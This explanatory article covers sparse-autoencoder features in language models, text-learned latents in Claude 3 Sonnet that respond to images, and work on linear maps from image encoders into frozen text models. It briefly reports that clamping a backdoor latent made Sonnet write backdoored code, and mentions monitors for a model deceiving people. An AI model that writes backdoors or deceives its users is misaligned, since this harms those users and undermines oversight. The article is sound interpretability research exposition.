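# Text-learned features that respond to images in language models, and what they show about concepts

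## Features, dictionaries and how an image enters a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Interpretability researchers try to match the numbers inside such a network with things people recognise, such as a city, a tone of voice or a programming error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, and found features for things described in text that also became active when the model received pictures of those things. The obvious interpretation is that the model has one concept that both words and pictures activate. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what a feature is, how researchers find one, and what happens to a picture before it reaches the language model.

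### Tokens and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then modifies. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers alternate with small feed-forward networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both as operations on the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention carries information from one position to another, and in a model that generates text, only from earlier positions to later ones. The feed-forward networks work on each position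 separately.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that interact with it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. Researchers looking for meaning there therefore have to look for directions, which may be at any angle to the axes.

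### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that such meaningful directions exist. Under it, an activation vector x is a weighted sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and zᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present. A feature, in this usage, is a property that a model is supposed to represent as a direction in its activation space. The hypothesis comes in two strengths, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates: in the weak form some features are approximately linear, in the strong form all or nearly all of them are. A claim about one feature for one bridge needs only the weak form. A method that tries to break up the entire activation leans on something closer to the strong one.

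A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, which seems far too few for all the features a language model needs. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, whose number can grow exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions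 with less interference because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds how many features can be packed into a given number of dimensions. Let m be the number of possible features and k the largest number present at once. A number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature with a simple dot product, within a fixed error, and the paper proves that the requirement cannot be much lower. So m can be exponential in the number of dimensions, provided that k stays small. The paper also distinguishes the direction a feature adds to the activation from the direction along which one measures it. The two can differ, but the measuring vector for one feature must be nearly orthogonal to the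 directions that other features add.

None of this guarantees that each concept has its own direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting texts may include other factors that happened to occur alongside the target concept, even when the target is linear.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, one can try to recover that set from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, which is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. Templeton and colleagues call these units features. "Latent" is a more cautious term, since a unit is only an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one.

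Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder computes its activation value,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, plus a constant vector c, to give a reconstruction:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

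‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The second term multiplies each fᵢ by the length of dᵢ because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty almost to zero by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, with no change to the reconstruction.

An invented example with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. All biases are zero, and a sentence about a bridge in fog produces the activation x = (2.6, 0.8).

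| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder direction | eᵢ · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fog | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Desert | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is exact, and the sparsity penalty is 3λ. Measuring along the decoder directions would have given 2.6 for bridge and 2.2 for fog, both too high, because the directions overlap. The encoder vectors avoid this double counting because each is at right angles to the other feature's decoder direction.

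For a sentence about a desert, with x = (0, −1), the desert latent correctly reads 1.0, but the bridge latent reads 0.75 even though the text doesn't mention a bridge. Three directions can't fit into two dimensions without this kind of interference. A bias of −0.75 on the bridge latent would reduce the false reading to zero, but it would also reduce the correct reading in the first sentence from 2.0 to 1.25. The same trade-off occurs in real dictionaries, in thousands of dimensions, which is one reason to distrust weak activations.

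Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Other dictionaries enforce sparsity directly. The TopK scheme, used in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), keeps only the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero.

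### How a latent gets its label

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common, and they now mostly use another language model for the second step. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives GPT-5 the 15 texts with the highest activations and has it propose a description. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not. A labeller given only texts that activate the latent has little chance of detecting that its description is too broad.

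The resulting label is a hypothesis about what the latent responds to, and it can be wrong. One latent from Claude 3 Sonnet became active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues found that it did not respond to misspelt English prose but did respond to division by zero in code with no spelling mistakes. The first example fits the labels "typos" and "errors in code" equally well, but the other two results fit only "errors in code".

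Labels also describe a latent's strongest activations, which *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes are the easiest to interpret. For four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about a thousand activating examples each, from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits cleanly). Examples with strong activations scored well, and those with weaker activations scored less well. This measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They found it much harder to measure sensitivity, or whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, partly because a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. A label derived from texts is also a hypothesis formed without images, so applying it to an image extends it to a new kind of input.

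### From a picture to image tokens

A common way to give a language model sight is to join it to a separate image encoder. LLaVA, the system that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a simple case. The image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. These vectors have the wrong length for the language model and, more importantly, mean nothing to it. An adapter, also called a projector, converts them. In LLaVA it is a single matrix W:

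H = W · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's patch vectors and H holds the image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The image tokens join the word tokens in the input sequence, and every layer processes both in the same way. An image token need not match any word in the vocabulary. Later versions of LLaVA replace the matrix with a small multilayer network, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes. This matters for interpretation because the network can compute new distinctions, whereas a matrix can only re-express what the encoder has already represented linearly.

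*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Each picture becomes 256 image tokens, placed after the start-of-sequence marker and before the user's text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the user's text cannot affect the image tokens. A latent active on an image token is therefore responding to the picture, or to something the adapter adds to every picture.

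In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that only about 60% of image tokens carry meaning specific to the image. The other 40% or so are nearly the same whatever the image shows, and they could be deleted without loss of performance. A latent that responds to one of these tokens will respond to almost any photograph, so an experimenter needs to know which image tokens activated it.

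### Three training arrangements

In the first arrangement, only the adapter is trained. The language model and the image encoder are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change. LLaVA's first training stage does this with 595,000 captioned pictures, adjusting W until the frozen language model, given the image tokens, assigns high probability to the right caption. Venhoff and colleagues kept both parts frozen throughout, following an earlier framework called LiMBeR. Freezing the language model helps interpretability because a dictionary made from its text activations still describes the same network. Venhoff and colleagues had a small mismatch anyway, because their dictionaries came from the base version of Gemma-2-2b and their frozen model was the instruction-tuned version. Even when the language model is frozen, the adapter is not neutral, because training on captions shaped it to produce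 vectors that make this particular model output the right words.

In other setups, such as LLaVA's second stage, training changes the language model's weights as well as the adapter's. Liu and colleagues trained both on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, and left the encoder frozen. A dictionary from the original language model may still work well on the changed one, but researchers would need to check. A response to images could also reflect what the language model learned from pictures during this training.

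The remaining arrangement trains one network on text and images together. In the version that *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls early fusion, a single transformer processes tokens of every kind in a shared space, with no separate frozen encoder. Researchers can still build a dictionary for such a model from text alone, but the model itself has trained on images, so a response to pictures is much less surprising. The field has been moving toward this arrangement, according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early fusion beat the design that joins a separate encoder to a language model in every comparison, though by a shrinking margin. Frozen models provide the cleanest findings available, but the field is moving away from them.

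### What the image encoder already knows

Both LLaVA and the model of Venhoff and colleagues take their image encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of each picture and its own text, and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations, which number about a billion in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Language has therefore shaped the image encoder before any adapter connects it to a language model, and training most rewards the encoder for learning distinctions that people tend to write down. Image and text vectors can still occupy different regions of their shared space, a separation known as the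 modality gap.

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is an image encoder trained on 142 million images without text. During training, a "student" network is given one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network, a slowly updated average of the student, on a different crop. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. This is called self-supervised learning because the training targets come from the images themselves. Human categories still influenced the training data, since Oquab and colleagues selected images for their similarity to existing collections such as ImageNet, which people had sorted by noun. If a text-learned latent responds to images encoded by CLIP, the match may be largely due to the captions CLIP was trained on. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so if a latent responds to images it encodes, language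 could have entered mainly through the adapter's own training on captions.

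## The claim to be tested and the Claude 3 Sonnet result

The claim that a feature "learned from text" responds to pictures can mean three things. The dictionary may have been trained only on text, the language model may have been trained only on text, or the picture may have been given to the model as text characters. A bridge latent that is active on a picture of a bridge can look the same in all three cases, but it supports a different conclusion in each.

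### Three meanings of "learned from text"

The weakest claim concerns only the dictionary. Researchers train it on activations from text and then apply it to activations from images. The language model itself may have trained on any number of pictures. If a bridge latent responds strongly to a photograph of a bridge, the model currently represents the photographed bridge partly along a direction that it also uses for the written one. Training the dictionary only on text also rules out an artefact. If the model used somewhat different directions for bridges in text and bridges in images, a dictionary trained on both could learn a direction between the two, and the resulting latent would be active on both. Text-only training does not pull a latent toward the image direction, although the latent may still respond weakly to images if the directions overlap.

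This claim leaves open where the correspondence came from. Suppose a developer trains a model to caption photographs. The model has to output "Golden Gate Bridge" after a photograph of the bridge, and its later layers can already produce related words from the activations caused by the written name. Training can succeed by making the earlier layers turn the photograph into similar activations. The bridge latent in a dictionary trained only on text would then be active on the photograph, even if the model had no such correspondence before caption training.

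Experiments on frozen text-only models test the stronger claim that the language model's own weights come only from text. Pictures cannot have created the bridge direction in such a model, or changed what later layers do with it. If the direction responded to pictures of the bridge, that would show that text alone gave the model a direction that an adapter can reach from a picture. The adapter learned the link between picture and direction from captions, so language still helped create that link.

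Many systems fall between these two claims because their developers start with a text-only language model and then fine-tune it on images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) point out that it is still unclear how the language model's representations adapt during this training, and they use stage-wise model diffing to isolate the changes. To show that a fine-tuned model learned a shared direction from text, researchers need a comparison like this, or at least a test on the model before image training.

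The phrase can also describe pictures written as text, such as faces drawn in keyboard characters or SVG code. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports features that respond both to the eyes in such drawings and to prose about eyes. The drawings don't pass through an image encoder or adapter, so this result shows that a model can work out what a drawing depicts from its characters, but it doesn't test whether the features respond to image tokens. Anthropic calls these features cross-modal too, so readers can't tell from that word alone which claim an author is making.

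### The Claude 3 Sonnet latents

The study that started this line of work, published by Templeton and colleagues in May 2024, makes its claim about the dictionary. They studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was already in public use and accepted images. They trained their three dictionaries on text resembling parts of Sonnet's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant. They chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They do not describe how Sonnet takes in images or which images it was trained on, so nobody outside Anthropic can use the result to separate what Sonnet learned from text from what it learned from images.

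They examined four latents in most detail:

| Latent | Dictionary size (latents) | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34 million | Most strongly, references to the bridge; more weakly, similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions |
| Brain sciences | 34 million | Neuroscience books and courses, cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy |
| Monuments and tourist attractions | 1 million | The Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge, the Sistine Chapel |
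| Transit infrastructure | 1 million | Trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes; weakly, instructions about which through-holes to use in a mechanical part |

All four latents were also active on relevant images. For each one, Templeton and colleagues show example texts and images, at both low and high activation, beside a plot of its activations. The brain sciences latent is a less obvious case than the bridge latent, because a field of study has no single appearance.

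Two latents for computer security responded to pictures that have even less in common with the texts behind their labels. One is active on code with security vulnerabilities and also responded to images of people bypassing security measures. The other is active on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) and also responded to images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that secretly record typing), and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. Visual resemblance cannot explain this, since a necklace looks nothing like source code. The pictures suggest that "backdoor" is too narrow a label and that the latent responds to concealed access or surveillance more generally. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the jewellery because they usually contain writing, which the model could read without recognising the object.

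Templeton and colleagues chose these images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and had built a tool for finding images that strongly activate a given latent. This is a good way to discover what a latent responds to but a poor way to estimate how often it responds, because a search through enough pictures will usually find a few that fit. They do not report how many pictures they looked at before choosing.

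One example in the study works in the other direction, from an image to the latents active on it. Some latents were strongly active on many images regardless of content, so the researchers discarded every latent that was active on a control image, a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the most active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The next two respond in text to places and things in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

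This is better evidence than the displays of chosen images, since the bridge latent had to outrank millions of others. The same latent also ranked first for the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next three latents for that word respond to particular words: "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", and "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges. The fifth responds to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. As far as the two lists show, the picture and the phrase shared little besides their top latent. The comparison is rough, because the text list came from one token and had no control image to filter it. It still suggests that the model can have a latent that responds to both the picture and the phrase without representing them in the same way overall.

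### What the study did not measure

The claim that a latent responds to images of a thing can refer to at least three quantities: the share of bridge pictures that activate the bridge latent, the share of pictures activating that latent that show the bridge, and, among all latents whose labels name something that can be pictured, the share that respond to matching pictures. Templeton and colleagues report none of these. Their specificity scores relate to the second quantity, but only for text, and they warn that the four latents they scored are not representative of the dictionaries.

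Anthropic made a broader claim in its public announcement than in the study. It listed features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax, then described "these features" as multimodal and multilingual. The study applies that description to "many features" and gives no rate, so "many" could mean most latents with labels that can be pictured or a few hundred out of millions.

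Even on text, nobody had measured how reliably the bridge latent detects the bridge. The study's closest check used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation on every sentence. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tried to measure this sensitivity directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 128-token snippets of text for their relevance to each of the four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the snippets to give enough data. For the other three concepts, the labels did not describe the latents perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic. If a topic is spread over several latents in text, a picture about that topic may activate only some of them, and a test of a single latent would miss the rest.

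A missing response would also be hard to interpret, because the dictionaries are incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in text. Things that people often photograph but seldom write about are therefore likely to have no latent, even if the model knows about them.

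The choice of dictionary may also matter. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists latents related to safety, and a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, counted 22 of them from the smallest dictionary. Only seven of these had a related latent on the list for the largest dictionary. A commenter replied that the list was not exhaustive and that a full search would probably find more matches. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether a second dictionary trained on the same model would contain the same image-responsive latents.

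### Steering by clamping a latent

A latent could respond reliably to something and have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Templeton and colleagues changed the activation of one latent and observed the output, a method called steering. Let x be the residual stream vector at some token. The dictionary reconstructs part of it, x̂, and leaves an error x − x̂. The researchers keep the error as it is, replace latent i's activation with a fixed value c, and pass the result on to the later layers. Since x̂ is a sum with one term for each latent, only one term changes, and the new vector is

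x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

They call this clamping and do it at every token. They express c as a multiple of the highest activation the latent reached on the dictionary's training data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the bridge latent had an activation of 2.0 and the direction (1, 0). If 2.0 were also its maximum, clamping it to ten times that value would move x from (2.6, 0.8) to (20.6, 0.8), far outside the range the model normally works in.

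When the Golden Gate Bridge latent was clamped to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Clamping the transit latent to five times its maximum led Sonnet to mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Clamping a latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made Sonnet predict an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. Sonnet also wrote a program containing a backdoor when the backdoor latent was clamped.

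Setting a latent usually had interesting effects only at values beyond those it reached on its own. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, when several related ones would normally be active together. At around a hundred times the latent's natural maximum, the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

These experiments are good evidence that the direction dᵢ affects what Sonnet writes, in a way that fits the label. Because they used text prompts, they do not show that the latent's response to images affects what Sonnet writes. The two kinds of evidence also concern different vectors, since an image activates a latent through its encoder vector eᵢ and clamping adds its decoder direction dᵢ. To connect them, a researcher could show Sonnet a picture of the bridge, set the bridge latent to zero, and see whether the model still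 names the bridge. The study does not report this test.

### Is a latent what its strongest examples suggest?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". Its author concluded from the study's own plot of specificity scores that, at this latent's median activation, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only at very high activations, which the author estimated by eye at less than 10% of the total. This is hard to see in the study's examples because they are sampled equally from evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation. An interval near the top gets as many examples as one near the bottom, even if the top interval contains a tiny fraction of the activations.

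This matters less for steering than for detecting errors. Someone steering a model can clamp the latent to a high value, where the label fits. But an alarm that goes off whenever the "code error" latent is active would produce many false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them would miss some real errors.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* contains an answer to this. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that specificity falls as activations weaken, but they do not expect very weak activations to mean much. Setting the weakest to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. They add that the largest activations, which fit the labels well, affect behaviour most. A commenter on the forum post mostly agreed, and proposed weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 at ten tokens about the bridge and an activation of 1 at ninety tokens about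 other things. The label fits 10% of the activations but 53% of the total activation (100 of 190 units). The commenter also noted that small activations still have some effect on the model's predictions, so the other 47% isn't just noise.

The claim about impact holds better within one latent than between latents. To a first approximation, the effect of removing latent i on the model's preference for one next word over another is

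fᵢ(x) × (g · dᵢ)

where g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive that preference is to small changes in x. For a given latent in a given context, doubling the activation doubles the estimated effect. But g · dᵢ varies greatly from one latent to another, so a strongly active latent may barely affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues compared activations with the measured effects of removal on two text prompts, and the correlation was only 0.12. For the formula's estimates it was about 0.81. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, and the California latent, which had one of the largest, ranked 97th by activation.

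Both results affect how to judge a latent's response to an image. If a photograph activates the bridge latent at a twentieth of its maximum, the evidence from text gives little reason to think the label applies. Anyone reporting an image response should say how strong it is compared with the latent's activations on text. Even a strong response doesn't show that the model uses the latent to answer a question about the photograph.

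### Images as a test of generalisation

Templeton and colleagues value the image result mainly for its relevance to safety rather than to concepts. They hope that interpretability can eventually serve as a "test set for safety", revealing whether a model that behaved well in training will also behave well in use. This requires an analysis to hold on inputs unlike those used to develop it. Image activations are, in their words, "dramatically off-distribution" for a dictionary trained on text, yet its latents responded to images in ways that fitted their labels. Templeton and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, along with the finding that latents often respond both to abstract discussion of a thing and to concrete examples of it. But they call the observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them.

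The argument depends on how much image activations differ from text activations. Photographs and sentences have little in common as inputs, but the dictionary receives only vectors from the middle of Sonnet, after half the model's layers have processed the input. Images were new to the dictionary, but Sonnet already accepted them. If Sonnet's training had taught those layers to turn a picture of a bridge into something close to what the written name produces, the dictionary would receive a vector fairly similar to those it was trained on. One could measure the difference by checking how well the dictionary reconstructs image activations, compared with at least 65% of the variance for text. The study gives no such figure for images.

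The latents that were strongly active on many unrelated pictures are also evidence against the dictionary as a whole having generalised well. Their labels cannot have fitted all of those pictures unless they were as general as "pictures". The dictionary did generalise well enough for the researchers to find the bridge latent at the top of a list, but only after they had filtered the list.

The change from text to images also differs from the changes that matter most for safety. A monitor for deception, for example, would have to work when a model is deceiving people in circumstances its developers did not foresee. Sonnet's developers meant it to handle images, and anyone can look at a photograph and check whether a latent's label fits it. There may be no equally simple way to find out that a label for deception no longer fits.

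## Giving images to a language model trained only on text

Claude 3 Sonnet already accepted images when Templeton and colleagues applied a text dictionary to it, so its bridge latent cannot show what a model learns from text alone. Showing that requires a language model that has never trained on images. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues built LiMBeR, a system around such a model, two years before the Sonnet study (*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, 2022). They tested whether the language model could describe a picture when they trained only one linear map in the system. They did not look for features inside the language model.

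### One trained map between two frozen models

The language model in LiMBeR is GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and learned only from text. As in the original LLaVA, a single matrix, here called P, turns the output of a frozen image encoder into image tokens. In LiMBeR, each token has length 4,096. GPT-J receives the image tokens, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text. Merullo and colleagues trained P on about 3 million captioned images and changed nothing else.

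They repeated this with image encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP trained on full captions. NF-ResNet50 trained without sentences, but it learned to sort photographs into categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. BEIT learned by predicting the contents of hidden image patches, without labels or text. They also tested untrained encoders with random weights and a version of BEIT further trained on image classification.

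| Image encoder | Language in its training | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | None | 4.8 | 49.5 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 63.6 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 68.9 | 43% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned on classification | Category labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | – |
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 59% |

CIDEr-D scores a caption higher when it uses the informative words that people used for the same picture. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits the picture, so a caption that calls a pool a lake can still get a partial score. Both columns are for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The last column is from a separate test on pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

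The BEIT row is the closest to a test of training on text alone. GPT-J was trained only on text and BEIT only on images, yet the captions were far better than those from an untrained encoder. The two models must therefore organise some information similarly enough for P to connect them. As with DINOv2, language could still have influenced the result through the captions used to train the adapter and through people's choice of training photographs.

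### How much the encoder's exposure to language mattered

Scores rose steadily with the amount of language in the encoder's training, but part of the rise may come from differences in the number of image tokens. NF-ResNet50 supplied only 2 per picture, against 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT, and Merullo and colleagues say they did not control for this. BEIT and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture and number of tokens, so comparing them avoids the problem. Fine-tuning on classification more than doubled BEIT's CIDEr-D score, from 22.3 to 51.0. On NoCaps, another captioning test, fine-tuned BEIT scored slightly higher than CLIP (45.3 against 43.9).

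Category labels were therefore nearly as useful as captions. Fine-tuned BEIT had learned which photographs people group under the same noun, and this seems to be much of what the original BEIT lacked. It still hadn't processed any words, because a classifier receives each label only as a number.

In the animal test, GPT-J named the right animal only 13% of the time with BEIT, but its wrong answers were usually close. Merullo and colleagues measured closeness with Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how near two words are in WordNet's hierarchy. Wrong answers scored about 0.8 with BEIT, NF-ResNet50 and CLIP. With BEIT, an animal and the one GPT-J most often mistook it for shared 62% of their listed properties, such as having claws or stripes. BEIT's output gave GPT-J enough information to identify something like a squirrel, but often not enough to distinguish a squirrel from a rabbit.

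P might have lost the finer distinctions when passing the encoder's output to GPT-J. To check, Merullo and colleagues trained linear classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs, and found that BEIT usually represented fine categories less well than the other two. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur in the encoder. So if a latent labelled "squirrel" in a frozen language model also responds to rabbits when BEIT supplies the images, the cause may be BEIT rather than the language model.

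Captions can overstate how much visual information a system has. If GPT-J recognises a beach, it may add that someone is building a sandcastle, because the phrase is likely in text. Merullo and colleagues call this "runoff" and used question answering as a further check. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 37.0% of questions correctly with no image, 37.4% with an untrained image encoder, 40.3% with CLIP and 31.7% with BEIT. BEIT's image tokens were good enough for a rough caption, but on questions about details they made GPT-J less accurate than it was with no image.

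Changing the language model brought little benefit. Merullo and colleagues trained their own copy of MAGMA, a similar system that also trains the image encoder and extra layers inside GPT-J. It scored 47.5 on COCO, while the frozen system with CLIP scored 54.9. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) extended the approach by training linear layers that map images into a frozen language model's input space and text into a visual space.

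### Why might a linear map be enough?

Merullo and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that language models and vision models learn structurally similar conceptual spaces. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix dimensions, but it cannot separate two pictures that the encoder gives the same vector, or bend one arrangement of points into a very different one. If a linear map succeeds, much of the needed structure must already be in the models' representations.

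A linear map followed by GPT-J is enough to turn the encoder's output into captions. This is a weaker finding than saying that the encoder's space and GPT-J's space are linear transformations of each other. For BEIT, the map P has about 4 million weights, which were trained to make GPT-J produce the right words, and GPT-J then applies 28 nonlinear layers to the result. The similarity might appear only after several of those layers, or it might be limited to the distinctions that captions need.

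One way to avoid this ambiguity is to compare a vision model with a language model without training anything between them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did this for many pairs of models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same scene, and a network that learns enough about either photographs or captions must represent some of what produced them. Huh and colleagues also argue that few representations can serve many tasks, so models that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. They note that models that learn from different senses may never converge completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

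### Measuring similarity by nearest neighbours

The vectors of two models may have different lengths and unrelated axes, so one can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together. They took n pictures with captions and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For pair i, let Aᵢ be the k pairs whose pictures are nearest to its picture in the vision model, and Bᵢ the k pairs whose captions are nearest to its caption in the language model. The similarity of the two models is the average overlap:

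(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means that the two models always agree on the k nearest neighbours, and 0 means that they never share one. Here is an invented example with five pairs and k = 2:

| Pair | Nearest by picture | Nearest by caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | Surfer, wolf | Wolf, cat | 1/2 |
| Wolf in snow | Skier, dog | Dog, cat | 1/2 |
| Surfer on a beach | Dog, skier | Skier, dog | 2/2 |
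| Skier in snow | Wolf, surfer | Surfer, wolf | 2/2 |
| Cat on a sofa | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2/2 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. This is less impressive than it looks, because two random choices of neighbours would overlap by k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. The score doesn't depend on the neighbours' order or exact distances.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, in a roughly linear relationship, and more capable vision models agreed more with language models. CLIP's image encoders agreed most, as expected from their training on captions, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet categories lowered that agreement. In LiMBeR, however, training BEIT on categories had made its representations easier for GPT-J to use. Category labels therefore appear to help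 an encoder trained without language but to remove something from one trained with a lot of it.

These results make LiMBeR's success less surprising, but neighbour overlap does not measure how well a linear map between two models would work. Suppose one model separates animals mainly by colour and slightly by species, while another does the reverse. Their nearest neighbours could differ a great deal, although a linear map that shrinks one dimension and stretches the other would match them perfectly. Conversely, points along a straight line can have the same neighbours as points along a gentle curve, but no linear map turns the line into the curve.

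### Criticism of the measure

Since 2024, researchers have mostly disputed how much agreement between vision and language models remains under more careful measurement. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that the evidence is observational and coarse, and that alignment is hardest where small differences in meaning matter. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that vision and language models share distinctions subtle enough to match human judgements.

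Large models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a model deeper or wider can inflate similarity scores. Depth matters partly because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper model has more chances of a high score. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairs many times, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recompute the score each time. A real similarity should be clearly higher than the shuffled scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind, with 500 shuffles for each of 204 pairs of vision and language models.

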